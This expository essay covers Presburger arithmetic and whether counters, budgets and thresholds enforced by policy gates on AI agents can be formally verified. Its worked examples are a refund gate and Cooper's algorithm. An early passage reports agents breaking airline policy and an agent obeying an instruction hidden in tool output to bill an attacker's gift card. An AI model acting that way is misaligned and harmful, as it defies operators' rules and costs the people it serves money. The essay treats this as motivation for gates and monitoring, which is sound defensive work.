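# Presburger arithmetic and the feasibility of verifying counters, budgets and thresholds in AI agents

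## The question and the argument behind it

Presburger arithmetic is the logic of whole numbers with addition and order. Its formulas can compare sums and make claims about every number or about some number, but they cannot multiply one variable by another. Mojżesz Presburger, a student of the logician Alfred Tarski in Warsaw, published a proof in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any given sentence of this logic is true. Computer scientists later began using the logic to check programs, because much of what programs do is counting. In *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, Haase calls it the "first-choice logic" for reasoning about systems with infinitely many states. It also has a bad reputation because any procedure that decides it must, on some sentences, run for longer than any practical computer could.

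AI agents now spend money, send messages and change records under numerical limits, and the people who deploy them would like proof that the limits hold. These limits look like statements of Presburger arithmetic, a logic in which deciding whether a statement is true can take an extremely long time in the worst case. Does that worst case make the proof infeasible?

### Agents and gates

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call, for example to look up a booking or issue a refund. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up as a model, its tools and an environment, such as a database, that the tools read and change. The agent works through a task by making one tool call after another. A run is the sequence of these calls, with their arguments and results.

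Operators usually write the rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them, which can work badly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter model at a simulated airline help desk. When only its instructions restrained it, 66.3% of the calls that changed anything (234 of 353) broke the airline's policy. The figure was still 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about asking the customer to confirm. Outsiders can also steer a model. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (2026), an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output and bills a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Other failures are simple overspending, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 such incidents.

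A policy gate is ordinary code between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. In the airline trials of Yu and colleagues, a gate brought the share of violating calls down to 2.6% (3 of 116), and each decision took microseconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now offers a gate as a commercial product. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the product intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates every request before letting it through.

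A gate is much easier to reason about than the language model behind it. The gate's rules are a few lines of code, and although nobody can specify in advance what the model will propose, a proof about the gate can assume that the model might propose anything.

### A refund agent with a budget

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. Write s for the dollars it has refunded so far, n for the number of refunds it has made, and r for the refund it now proposes, all of them whole numbers. Both s and n start at 0. The gate allows the refund only if

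0 < r ≤ 100, s + r ≤ 500 and n ≤ 7.

After an allowed refund, s becomes s + r and n becomes n + 1. A blocked proposal changes nothing.

The condition r ≤ 100 is a threshold on a single refund, s + r ≤ 500 is a budget, and n ≤ 7 is a limit on a counter. The gate tests n before adding to it, so an eighth refund can go through but a ninth cannot. Without the budget, the gate could allow eight refunds of $100, for a total of $800. All the conditions are linear constraints, meaning equations or inequalities between sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. For example, 2x + y ≤ 500 is linear, but xy ≤ 500 is not, because it multiplies two variables.

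Limits of this form appear in the literature on agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a payments assistant whose total transfers to any one recipient in a day must never exceed a cap c. The gate for that rule checks whether the amount already spent plus the new transfer v is at most c. This is the refund agent's budget test with a separate total for each recipient and day.

What the shop wants to know is that spending never exceeds 500, in any run. Trying the runs one at a time is hopeless: eight refunds of between 1 and 100 dollars can come in 10¹⁶ different sequences, before the budget cuts any of them off. The standard way round this is to look for an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is s ≤ 500. It holds at the start, because 0 ≤ 500. That every step preserves it is the following claim:

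for every s, n and r, if s ≤ 500, 0 < r ≤ 100, s + r ≤ 500 and n ≤ 7, then s + r ≤ 500.

The left side is the assumption that the invariant held before the refund and that the gate allowed the refund. The right side is the conclusion that the invariant still holds afterwards, when the total is s + r. A formula like this is called a verification condition, because its truth guarantees that a program has a stated property. The phrase "for every" is a quantifier, written ∀, as is "there exists", written ∃.

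A claim about every s, n and r is true exactly when no values break it, so one way to prove it is to hunt for a violation and come up empty. A violation would have to satisfy all of these at once:

s ≤ 500, 0 < r ≤ 100, s + r ≤ 500, n ≤ 7 and s + r > 500.

The third constraint contradicts the last for all values of s and r, so no violation exists and the verification condition is true. The total therefore stays within 500 in every run, however long the run and whatever the model proposes. The argument is short because the gate tests the same quantity that the shop wants to limit.

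Now suppose a programmer writes s ≤ 500 where the gate should have s + r ≤ 500. The mistake is a natural one, since it reads as "carry on until the budget is gone". The hunt for a violation now has one constraint fewer to satisfy:

s ≤ 500, 0 < r ≤ 100, n ≤ 7 and s + r > 500.

The values s = 450, r = 100 and n = 5 satisfy all the conditions, and the total rises to $550. A real run can reach that total with four refunds of $100, one of $50, and then another of $100. The highest total this gate permits is $600, when the agent has spent exactly $500 and asks for $100 more. Tests in which the proposed refunds add up to $500 or less can't reveal the fault, because the two gates behave identically on those runs.

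### A proof about all runs, and a check on one action

When the correct gate receives the proposal r = 100 at s = 450, it adds the two numbers, gets 550, compares that with 500 and blocks the refund. This is a runtime check, which tests one proposed action on its actual values. It requires an addition and a few comparisons, and contains no unknowns or quantifiers.

The faulty gate also performs a runtime check. It compares 450 with 500 and pays out. Running the check more carefully would not help, because the rule itself is wrong. Attempting the proof exposes the error before any money moves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. A check made just before an action cannot cover actions the agent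 has yet to generate. An invariant closes that gap for the refund agent by turning a test of one step into a statement about every step.

Monitoring and proof can work together. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) expresses an agent's security policy in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, so that the monitor runs the same definition that the proof is about. The policies are stateful, so the verdict on an action can depend on what came before. For example, the monitor allows an upload command at first but denies the same command after the agent has copied sensitive data into the file.

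What can be proved about a gate depends on whether it has such a memory. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is a refund tool. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", and the rule tests whether the amount in the current request is under 500. The example keeps no running total, so two refunds of $400 both pass. Both meet the requirement as written, but the rule would not protect a shop that meant to limit its total refunds.

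The AWS rule also refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement permits. Ray calls a gate sound if no stream of proposals can get a violation past it, and transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a run that complies with the policy. A gate that blocked everything would be sound but useless. The refund gate with the wrong test is unsound. The AWS rule is sound on the amount but not transparent, because it blocks the $500 refund.

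Questions about usefulness tend to need more complicated formulas than questions about safety do. The shop might ask whether its agent can ever get stuck with money and refunds still in hand:

for every s and n with 0 ≤ s < 500 and 0 ≤ n ≤ 7, there exists an r with 0 < r ≤ 100 and s + r ≤ 500.

This is true, since r = 1 always works. But unlike the budget condition, which had only "for every", this formula switches from "for every" to "there exists", which logicians call a quantifier alternation. Much of the computation needed to decide Presburger formulas comes from such alternations.

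### Two arguments from the same logic

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always gives the correct answer, however long it takes. It is intractable if, as the instances grow, the hardest ones take too long for any practical computer to solve. Presburger arithmetic is the textbook example of a problem that is both, so people have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

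1. Properties of counters, budgets and thresholds are formulas of Presburger arithmetic.
2. Deciding Presburger formulas takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.
3. A problem with such a worst case cannot be solved at useful sizes.

If all that is right, nobody will verify the numerical limits of an agent of any useful size, and the refund gate is a misleading toy example.

The refund agent illustrates the premise about counters and budgets, because its conditions and the property the shop wants are all linear constraints. The premise about time is a theorem. *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Fischer and Rabin, 1974) proves that for every decision procedure and every sufficiently large n, there is a sentence of length n on which the procedure runs for more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive constant. With c set to 1 for illustration,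 n = 5 gives about four billion steps, which take a few seconds at a billion steps a second. At n = 6, the same machine needs about 585 years. The true constant may be far smaller, in which case the running time reaches these levels at larger values of n.

The classic source for the inference from a bad worst case to practical hopelessness is Meyer (1975), *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. Meyer had bad worst-case bounds for many logics, including Presburger's, and concluded that "mere decidability" does not even suggest that a practical procedure exists. He wrote that nearly all the known decidability results of logic were "inherently impractical".

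Four years after that lecture appeared in print, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) used this kind of result against program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Their main objection was that nobody would read or discuss a machine's proof the way mathematicians read and discuss theirs, but they also addressed the reply that a machine could do the checking. They called fully automated verifiers "out of the question" because the lower bounds on the length of formal proofs are immense and proofs about programs would hardly be shorter. They also repeated the image that closes Meyer's lecture, of a computer with proton-sized parts that would have to fill the universe to decide formulas of quite modest length. Meyer used that image for a different logic, whose variables can stand for finite sets of numbers and whose lower bound is a tower of exponentials that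 grows taller with the formula. The lower bound for Presburger arithmetic is doubly exponential, which is still severe, but Meyer's image is not evidence about the difficulty of verifying budgets.

The optimistic argument starts from the same premise, that properties of counters, budgets and thresholds are Presburger formulas. It then adds Presburger's result that an algorithm can decide every such formula. A computer can run that algorithm without human help, so verification can be automated. Someone who holds this view can also point out that this situation is rare. Once a logic of whole numbers has multiplication of variables as well as addition, no algorithm decides all of its sentences, so on this view anyone whose rules need only addition is fortunate.

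Both arguments need testing, beginning with the premise they share. That premise clearly holds for the refund gate, but less clearly for a budget in several currencies, where the gate multiplies a variable amount by a variable exchange rate. One of the rules for Ray's payments assistant forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, and whether a message contains personal information is not a question of arithmetic. If most of what operators care about is like that, the complexity of Presburger arithmetic hardly matters either way.

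Even where the shared premise holds, both arguments are incomplete. Fischer and Rabin proved that some sentence of each large length takes a very long time to decide. The pessimist still has to show that the sentences produced by gates and agents' plans are among these, or at least resemble them. Decidability guarantees an answer but doesn't limit how long it takes, so the optimist has to show that the answer comes soon enough to be useful. The refund condition took only a few lines to settle by hand. This is limited evidence for the optimist, because the lower bound describes what happens as formulas grow, and a company's real policy may run to hundreds of clauses.

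## How an algorithm settles every statement about addition

Two constraints in the refund gate's verification condition contradict each other, and noticing this completes the proof. Most formulas contain no contradiction this easy to see. Presburger's procedure applies fixed rewriting rules to a sentence until only "true" or "false" is left, so it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a contradiction.

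### What Presburger proved

Tarski posed the problem, and Presburger solved it in May 1928 and presented the solution at a congress in Warsaw in September 1929. Stansifer (1984) translated Presburger's paper into English and traced its history in *Presburger's Article on Integer Arithmetic*. Presburger began with axioms for adding integers, such as a + b = b + a, and proved that they are complete, meaning that for every sentence of the language, either the sentence or its negation follows from the axioms. A note added on an extra page of the proceedings states that the result still holds when the language includes ">".

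Any complete list of axioms yields a crude algorithm, which generates proofs until one proves the sentence or its negation. Presburger's proof of completeness gives a more direct algorithm, because it shows how to turn any sentence, step by step, into a statement about particular numbers, such as "3 divides 12". According to Stansifer, Martin Davis programmed this method in 1954 for a computer with only 1,024 words of memory, and the result was probably the first theorem-proving program.

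The logician Thoralf Skolem had already used the technique, quantifier elimination, in 1919, and Tarski had developed it into a general method. Stansifer suggests that Presburger never received a doctorate for the work because the technique was not new, although Haase considers the evidence for that story insufficient.

### Removing one quantifier at a time

To eliminate a quantifier is to find an equivalent formula that does without it. The question of whether the refund agent can get stuck contains a simple case:

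there exists an r with 0 < r ≤ 100 and s + r ≤ 500.

Whether the formula is true depends only on s, so it should be possible to state it without r. If any refund fits into the budget, the smallest one, r = 1, does too. The formula is therefore equivalent to s + 1 ≤ 500, or s ≤ 499.

The full question was whether such an r exists for every s and n with 0 ≤ s < 500 and 0 ≤ n ≤ 7. Eliminating r reduces it to whether every such s is at most 499. As with the budget condition, the algorithm settles this by looking for a violation, here an s that is below 500 and above 499. No integer is both, so the agent never gets stuck.

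*The First-Order Theory of Sets with Cardinality Constraints is Decidable* (Kuncak and Rinard, 2004) describes the general routine. The algorithm starts with the innermost quantifier, rewriting it as "not there exists not" if it is "for every". It eliminates that quantifier, then moves outwards to the next one, until no variables remain. The result is a combination of statements like 0 < 1, which a computer can evaluate. The algorithm therefore only needs a method for eliminating a single "there exists".

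Removing a quantifier sometimes requires symbols that the original language lacks. The formula "there exists an x with y = 2x" is true exactly when y is even. Without quantifiers, the language has only equations and comparisons such as y ≤ 7 or 2y > 31, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The truth value of each of these stops changing once y is large enough, and so does that of any combination of them. But "y is even" alternates between true and false forever, so no such combination can express it.

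Presburger's remedy was to add a divisibility condition for each fixed positive number d, written d | t in modern notation and meaning that d divides t. He expressed these conditions as congruences and defined them as abbreviations for formulas with "there exists". Stansifer admits that this looks like cheating, because the abbreviations only hide the quantifier. The justification is that once t is a particular number, one division settles whether d | t holds. The divisor must be a particular number, so 3 | x + 1 is allowed, but y | x is not, because y is a variable.

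### Cooper's algorithm

Presburger's procedure first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives joined by "or", with only "and" inside each alternative. This can make the formula much longer. A policy with 20 clauses, each offering two options, becomes a list of 2²⁰ alternatives, or just over a million. In 1972 David Cooper published a version that avoids this rewriting and now appears in most introductory accounts.

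As an example, suppose an agent buys software licences that come in packs of three. A customer needs x licences and will pay for at most one spare. The agent can fill the order exactly when

there exists a whole number k with x ≤ 3k ≤ x + 1.

If k could be any real number, k = x/3 would make the formula true for every x. Because k must be a whole number of packs, whether the formula is true depends on x, and Cooper's algorithm computes the condition x must meet.

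**Remove negations.** For whole numbers, "not a < b" means b < a + 1. Similarly, "3 does not divide t" means that 3 divides t + 1 or t + 2. The licence formula has no negations, so it is enough to write its two comparisons with "<":

x − 1 < 3k and 3k < x + 2.

**Give the variable a common coefficient.** Here k already appears as 3k in both places. In general the algorithm multiplies each constraint until the coefficients match. For example, 2k < a and b < 3k become 6k < 3a and 2b < 6k. It then gives the multiple a name of its own, u = 3k in this case, and records that u is divisible by 3:

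x − 1 < u, u < x + 2 and 3 | u.

**Collect the lower bounds.** A lower bound is an expression that u has to exceed. The only one here is x − 1.

**The algorithm replaces "there exists" with a finite list of candidates.** If some value of u works, subtracting 3 gives another multiple of 3 that is still less than x + 2. The new value therefore also works unless it no longer exceeds x − 1. Repeated subtraction eventually reaches the last value that works, which is at most 3 above x − 1 and so must be x, x + 1 or x + 2. The algorithm therefore needs to test only these three values.

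It remains to put each candidate into the constraints. The value u = x satisfies both comparisons, which leaves the condition 3 | x. Similarly, u = x + 1 leaves 3 | x + 1. The value u = x + 2 fails, because it is not less than x + 2. The formula with k is therefore equivalent to

3 | x or 3 | x + 1.

An order for five licences is fine, since two packs leave one spare. An order for four is not.

The same argument works for any formula F(u) after the first two steps. Let D be the least common multiple of all the divisors in it. As Jing, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifier Elimination Over the Integers*, state the rule, some u satisfies F exactly when at least one of these holds:

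- F(b + j) is true for some lower bound b and some j from 1 to D;
- F₋∞(j) is true for some j from 1 to D.

The second case covers formulas that remain true however far u falls, for instance because they have no lower bounds. A sufficiently negative u satisfies every upper bound and violates every lower bound, so F₋∞ is F with the upper bounds replaced by "true" and the lower bounds by "false". Only divisibility conditions are left, and these repeat every D steps, so checking D consecutive values of u is enough.

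That second case is what decides whether the agent can fill every order, in other words whether for every x there exists a suitable k. Rewriting "for every", the algorithm looks for an x that neither condition covers:

(3 | x + 1 or 3 | x + 2) and (3 | x + 2 or 3 | x + 3).

There are no bounds and D is 3, so the candidates are 1, 2 and 3. The first one works because 3 divides 1 + 2. The sentence "for every x there exists a k" is therefore false, with x = 1 as a counterexample. A customer who needs one licence has to buy three and has two spares.

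The list of candidates can be much longer than this. *Quantifier Elimination for Presburger Arithmetic* (2012), lecture notes from the Swiss university EPFL, works through a formula with three constraints that contain 3y, 2y and 5y, so the common coefficient is 30. One of the constraints requires 5y + 1 to be divisible by 4. After the multiplication, the divisors are 24 and 30, so D is 120. Eliminating y replaces the three short constraints with 120 alternatives, and the next elimination has to process all of them. This growth causes the method's long running times.

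Anyone who uses the algorithm to check a gate also relies on whoever programmed it. To address this, Chaieb and Nipkow (2005), in *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic*, implemented Cooper's algorithm inside a proof assistant and proved the implementation correct. Running the verified code directly was 200 times faster than a version that constructed a formal proof for each formula, and matched the speed of a decision procedure they coded by hand.

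### A question about coins

The licence question needed a "for every" followed by a "there exists". A well-known puzzle, the Frobenius coin problem, has the same structure. Suppose the shop pays refunds only in gift cards worth $5 and $8. What is the largest amount it cannot pay exactly? The answer is the number f that meets two conditions:

there are no x, y ≥ 0 with f = 5x + 8y, and

for every n > f, there exist x, y ≥ 0 with n = 5x + 8y.

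Both formulas contain only fixed multiples of variables, but the second makes a claim about infinitely many amounts, each with its own combination of cards. Checking amounts one at a time cannot prove it without some further argument.

Elimination first removes x from the statement "there exist x, y ≥ 0 with n = 5x + 8y". Since 5x = n − 8y, a suitable x exists exactly when 5 | n − 8y and 8y ≤ n. Replacing 8y with u adds the condition 8 | u. The only lower bound on u is 0, and the divisors 5 and 8 give D = 40, so the candidates for u are the numbers from 0 to 39. Of these, only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 are multiples of 8. The shop can therefore pay n dollars exactly when n − u is a nonnegative multiple of 5 for one of these five values of u.

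These five alternatives cover the five possible remainders on division by 5. The shop can pay every amount with remainder 0 from $0, remainder 3 from $8, remainder 1 from $16, remainder 4 from $24 and remainder 2 from $32. The largest amount it cannot pay is the last one before $32 with remainder 2, so f = 27, and the shop can pay any whole number of dollars from $28 on.

### Adding digit by digit

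In 1960 J. Richard Büchi described another way to decide formulas besides rewriting them, based on how children learn to add. To check that 54321 + 98765 = 153086, a person works through the columns from the right and needs to remember only whether there is a carry. Chistikov (2026), in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*, uses this sum to introduce finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read their input one symbol at a time. The addition automaton reads one column of digits at a time and needs only two states, "no carry" and "carry", however long the numbers are. The columns 1 + 5 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8 leave it in "no carry", and the column with 3, 7 and 0 moves it to "carry". The automaton accepts the sum if every column is correct and it finishes without a carry.

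An automaton for a whole formula accepts exactly those combinations of values that make the formula true. The algorithm builds it by combining automata for the individual constraints. For "and", it runs two automata side by side and requires both to accept. For "or", it requires at least one to accept. For "there exists x", it erases the row of digits that belongs to x and lets the automaton guess those digits, which takes some care when numbers have different lengths. Once no variables remain, the sentence is true if some route through the automaton leads to acceptance.

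"Not" is the operation that takes the most computation. If each input can follow only one route through the automaton, swapping acceptance and rejection is enough. After an erasure, the same input may follow several routes, some accepting and some not, so a swap would give wrong answers. The automaton must first be rebuilt so that each new state represents the set of old states it might be in. An automaton with m states has 2ᵐ such sets, so 20 states can become about a million. Repeated negations could in principle make the size grow as a tower of exponentials, but Haase cites a proof by Durand-Gasselin and Habermehl that automata built from Presburger formulas have a special structure that prevents this.

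In practice, the main difficulty is usually the size of the automata built partway through the construction. Habermehl, Havlena and colleagues (2024), in *Algebraic Reasoning Meets Automata in Solving Linear Integer Arithmetic (Technical Report)*, found that the largest of these was several orders of magnitude bigger than the smallest automaton for the finished formula. They address this by treating each state as a formula that the remaining digits must satisfy, then using algebra to simplify it. Take the numbers from 0 to 1000 that leave remainder 255 on division by 257. If the last binary digit is 0, the remaining digits must form a number between 0 and 500 that leaves remainder 256 on division by 257. Only 256 does, so the program can replace the formula with one that says the remaining digits form 256, and skip the other branches.

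This approach did far better on coin problems than general-purpose SMT solvers, which decide whether a formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. Habermehl and colleagues allowed one minute for each of 55 two-coin problems. Their program failed on 5, while the solvers Z3 and cvc5 failed on 51 and 54, respectively. Even the problem with coins of 3 and 5, for which the answer is 7, was too hard for cvc5. Automata suit these problems because they treat numbers as strings of digits and can represent a large set of solutions compactly. The result covers one family of formulas with alternation, so it doesn't mean that a solver would struggle with the refund gate.

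### Sets built from repeated steps

A third method describes the solutions geometrically. Each refund of r dollars raises the refund count n by 1 and the total s by r, so it moves the pair (n, s) by the step (1, r). If the only limit were $100 per refund, the agent could reach exactly the pairs obtained by starting at (0, 0) and taking the steps (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on up to (1, 100), each any number of times. A linear set consists of all the points that can be reached this way from one starting point with a finite list of steps, and a semilinear set is a union of finitely many linear sets. Seymour Ginsburg and Edwin Spanier proved in 1964 that the semilinear sets are exactly the sets that Presburger formulas can define.

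The amounts payable in gift cards form a linear set, with starting point 0 and steps 5 and 8. The elimination above split this set into five sequences, which start at 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 and rise in steps of 5.

With this representation, the algorithm handles "or" by joining two lists of linear sets. "There exists" is just as easy, since it drops a coordinate. For example, to find which totals are possible for some number of refunds n, the algorithm deletes the n coordinate from every starting point and step. "And" requires solving a system of linear equations to find where two sets overlap.

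Here too, negation can make the description far longer. The gift-card set needs only one starting point and two steps, but its complement among the natural numbers consists of 14 amounts: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 19, 22 and 27. In higher dimensions, the complement includes everything outside the region that the steps span and every gap inside it. Haase shows that the complement of a semilinear set is always semilinear, so the method can always continue.

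Cooper's algorithm has the opposite problem. A negation only reverses some comparisons and splits some divisibility conditions, but each "there exists" can multiply the length of the formula. Since "for every" is a "there exists" between two negations, a formula that alternates between the two quantifiers requires the harder operation whichever method a program uses.

### Where multiplication ends the guarantee

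Presburger saw that his method would not extend easily to multiplication. He pointed out at the end of his paper that a language with multiplication could state each case of Fermat's last theorem, such as the claim that no two positive cubes add up to a cube. A decision procedure would have to settle every case, and in 1929 nobody knew how to do that. David Hilbert hoped for a procedure that would decide all mathematical statements, and according to Haase, he regarded Presburger's work as a first step.

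The second step he wanted was impossible, because Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides every sentence about whole numbers with both addition and multiplication. This remains true even if the sentences may use only "there exists", as in the claim that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Jing and colleagues recall that Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm to decide all such claims. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists.

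The other two methods show why Presburger formulas cannot define multiplication. In one dimension, every semilinear set eventually repeats with a fixed period. A formula for multiplication would also let us define the set of squares (0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), which never settles into a fixed period because the gaps keep growing. No finite automaton can check x × y = z digit by digit either, because Büchi's construction would then decide every sentence with multiplication, contradicting Church's theorem.

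Adding squaring alone to Presburger arithmetic makes it undecidable, because squaring and addition together define multiplication through the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². Adding divisibility between two variables, y | x, also makes the full theory undecidable, as Julia Robinson proved in 1949.

Presburger arithmetic stays decidable under some extensions. Kuncak and Rinard proved that sentences about sets and their sizes are decidable by translating them into ordinary Presburger sentences. This covers a rule such as "contact at most 20 different customers", which limits the size of a set of people. Chistikov lists the function 2ˣ among the decidable extensions, although deciding sentences that use it takes much more computation. A rule that doubles an agent's waiting time after each failed attempt uses this function.

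If a purchasing agent always orders three items at price p, the rule 3p ≤ 500 is linear, because 3p is short for p + p + p. If the agent also chooses the quantity q, the rule becomes pq ≤ 500, which multiplies two variables and falls outside Presburger arithmetic. Similarly, limiting a tip t to 15% of a bill b gives the linear rule 100t ≤ 15b, but a percentage that varies between runs has to be a variable too, and the rule then multiplies it by b.

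Church's theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides all sentences with multiplication, but it does not make every such sentence hard to decide, and a product in a rule often causes no problem. When the agent proposes four items at $90, a runtime check multiplies two known numbers and compares $360 with the limit. The proof about the budget can also avoid the product. If c is the total charge, however the shop calculates it, and the gate tests s + c ≤ 500, the earlier proof works with c in place of r because it doesn't depend on where the amount came from.

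Treating the product as a single number loses the connection between the charge and its parts, so it can't be used to prove, for example, that an order of at most ten items at no more than $40 each stays under $500. But if the quantity q can only be a whole number from 1 to 10, the formula can list the ten possible charges as p, 2p, and so on up to 10p, where p is the price of one item. Each case is linear, so Cooper's algorithm applies again, though the formula becomes about ten times as long.

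## How bad the worst case is, and which formulas cause it

A purchasing rule can list one case for each quantity, which takes ten cases for one to ten items but four billion for quantities up to four billion. Much shorter formulas can express multiplication over that range without a multiplication sign. Such formulas make Presburger arithmetic very hard in the worst case, because a short formula that can multiply enormous numbers can also describe an enormously long computation. Deciding whether the formula is true then takes about as much work as running the computation.

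### The theorem of 1974

*Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* proves that every decision procedure takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of every sufficiently large length n. This holds even for nondeterministic procedures, which can guess values for the variables and then check them, and whose running time counts only the steps taken when the guesses are lucky. Real computers lack this advantage, so the bound applies to them too.

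The constant c is the same for all procedures, but the hard sentence may differ from one procedure to another.

### A short formula for a huge number

The construction starts with the formula x = 2y, called F₀(x, y). Applying it twice gives F₁:

there exists a z with x = 2z and z = 2y.

This is true exactly when x = 4y. Each later formula applies the previous one twice in the same way:

Fₙ₊₁(x, y): there exists a z with Fₙ(x, z) and Fₙ(z, y).

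Multiplying by a number twice is the same as multiplying by its square, so the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. In general, Fₙ(x, y) means x = 2^(2^n)·y.

So far this saves nothing. Each formula contains two copies of the one before, so F₁₀ contains 1,024 copies of F₀, and the multiplier 2^1024 takes only 1,025 binary digits to write out in full. Fischer and Rabin's formula needs one copy instead of two:

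Fₙ₊₁(x, y) is true exactly when there exists a z such that, for every u and v, if (u = x and v = z) or (u = z and v = y), then Fₙ(u, v).

The "if" clause excludes every pair (u, v) except (x, z) and (z, y), so this formula means the same as the earlier one. But each step now adds only a fixed amount of text, so the length of Fₙ is proportional to n. The multiplier is about 4.3 billion at n = 5 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ at n = 7. F₂₀ is roughly twice as long as F₁₀, but its multiplier has 315,653 decimal digits, compared with 309 for F₁₀. The technique is now named after Fischer and Rabin, although according to *On Presburger arithmetic extended with non-unary counting quantifiers* (2022), they credited it to earlier work by Fischer and Meyer and by Volker Strassen.

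The short version needs more quantifier alternations. Each step puts a "there exists" and a "for every" in front of the previous formula, so F₅ has ten alternating blocks of quantifiers, compared with two in the question of whether the refund agent can get stuck.

### Multiplication up to a limit

Each Fₙ multiplies by one fixed number, but a formula that describes computations has to multiply two variables, at least up to some limit. *Die Presburger Arithmetik ist hart für EXPTIME* (Kayser, 2021) constructs formulas Mₖ(x, y, p) that are true exactly when xy = p and x < 2^(2^k).

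The first of these, M₀, only has to handle x = 0 and x = 1. It is "x = 0 and p = 0, or x = 1 and p = y". The step from one formula to the next relies on the fact that every number below 2^(2^(k+1)) equals a² + b + d for some a, b and d below 2^(2^k). For example, 15 = 3² + 3 + 3, so

15y = 3(3y) + 3y + 3y.

This reduces a product with a large factor to five products with smaller factors: a·a, a·y, a·(ay), b·y and d·y. Writing out all five at each step would produce a formula with more than 5ᵏ symbols after k steps. Using "for every" again makes one copy enough, so the length is proportional to k. Kayser's version reuses variable names, so it uses only 14 quantified variables however large k is.

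M₅ covers every quantity below 2³² (about 4.3 billion) at any price, so it could replace the product in the purchasing rule pq ≤ 500 for any order a shop is likely to see. This doesn't contradict Church's theorem, because every Mₖ has a limit and no single formula covers all numbers.

To obtain the doubly exponential bound, Fischer and Rabin used remainders to reach a much higher limit. *Untere Schranken für die Komplexität log. Entscheidungsprobleme*, Heintz's lecture on their proof, gives the details. If two numbers leave the same remainder on division by every prime up to a given size, their difference is a multiple of the product of those primes. If both numbers are also smaller than that product, they must be equal. A formula can therefore test whether xy = z by comparing remainders. The multiplications this requires always have one small factor, so the formulas Mₖ can handle them.

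The product of all the primes below 2^(2^n) is roughly 2^(2^(2^n)), and the length of the formula that uses them is still proportional to n. For n = 5, the product has more than a billion digits. The method requires whole numbers because it uses remainders, which real numbers don't have. For the addition of real numbers, Fischer and Rabin's lower bound is only 2^(cn).

### From large numbers to long computations

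A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. A record of a run has one snapshot of the tape for each step. In T steps the machine can reach at most about T new cells, so the record contains about T² symbols. Replacing each symbol with a digit or a short group of digits turns the whole record into a single number.

A run of 2^(2^n) steps gives a number with about 2^(2^(n+1)) digits. The limited multiplication can handle a number of this size if its index is slightly larger than n. Multiplication can shift digits, so the formula can isolate any part of the record and check that each snapshot follows from the one before by the machine's rules.

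Heintz shows how to translate an input to any machine into a Presburger sentence of proportional length, provided the machine takes at most 2^(2^n) steps on inputs of length n. The sentence is true exactly when some number encodes a run in which the machine accepts that input.

The last step uses an older theorem that machines can solve more problems when given more time. Some problems can be solved in 2^(2^n) steps but not in 2^(2^(n/2)). A fast enough procedure for Presburger arithmetic would contradict this, because a machine could solve these problems within the smaller limit by translating each input into a sentence and deciding whether it is true.

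The constant c depends on how much longer the sentences are than the inputs. If they were 100 times as long, for example, c would be slightly below 1/100. The bound would then reach four billion steps for sentences of a little over 500 symbols. It would reach the 585-year computation from the earlier example at a little over 600 symbols, compared with six when c = 1.

### True sentences with no short proof

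The theorem also limits how short proofs can be. A nondeterministic procedure can decide a sentence by guessing a proof and checking it line by line. If all true sentences had short proofs, this procedure would run faster than the theorem allows. Fischer and Rabin therefore obtained the same bound for proof length. For any complete set of axioms that a computer can easily recognise, there are true sentences of length n whose shortest proof has more than 2^(2^(cn)) symbols.

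Better mathematicians or theorem provers cannot get around this, because no short proof exists. New axioms can shorten the proofs of particular sentences, but others will still have only very long proofs.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis appealed to lower bounds of this kind when they dismissed automated verifiers. They were right that some true statements have no proof of usable length, even in a logic this simple. But their assumption that proofs about programs would be hardly any shorter doesn't follow from the bound, and the refund condition, for example, has a one-line proof.

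### How much time is enough

Derek Oppen proved in 1973 that Cooper's algorithm decides any sentence of length n within 2^(2^(2^(pn log n))) steps, for some constant p. This triply exponential upper bound is one exponential above the lower bound. Oppen thought it might be hard to improve, because turning a procedure that guesses into one that doesn't seems to add an exponential to the running time by itself. According to Chistikov, the methods based on automata and semilinear sets can also decide every sentence in triply exponential time. The memory requirement is lower because an algorithm can reuse memory, and doubly exponential memory is enough.

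Weispfenning (1997) found in *Complexity and Uniformity of Elimination in Presburger Arithmetic* that removing all quantifiers from a formula essentially requires triply exponential time, which he said "seems to preclude practical applications". This task is harder than deciding whether a sentence is true. He also found that a slightly weaker form of elimination, which may leave some quantifiers over bounded ranges, takes less time.

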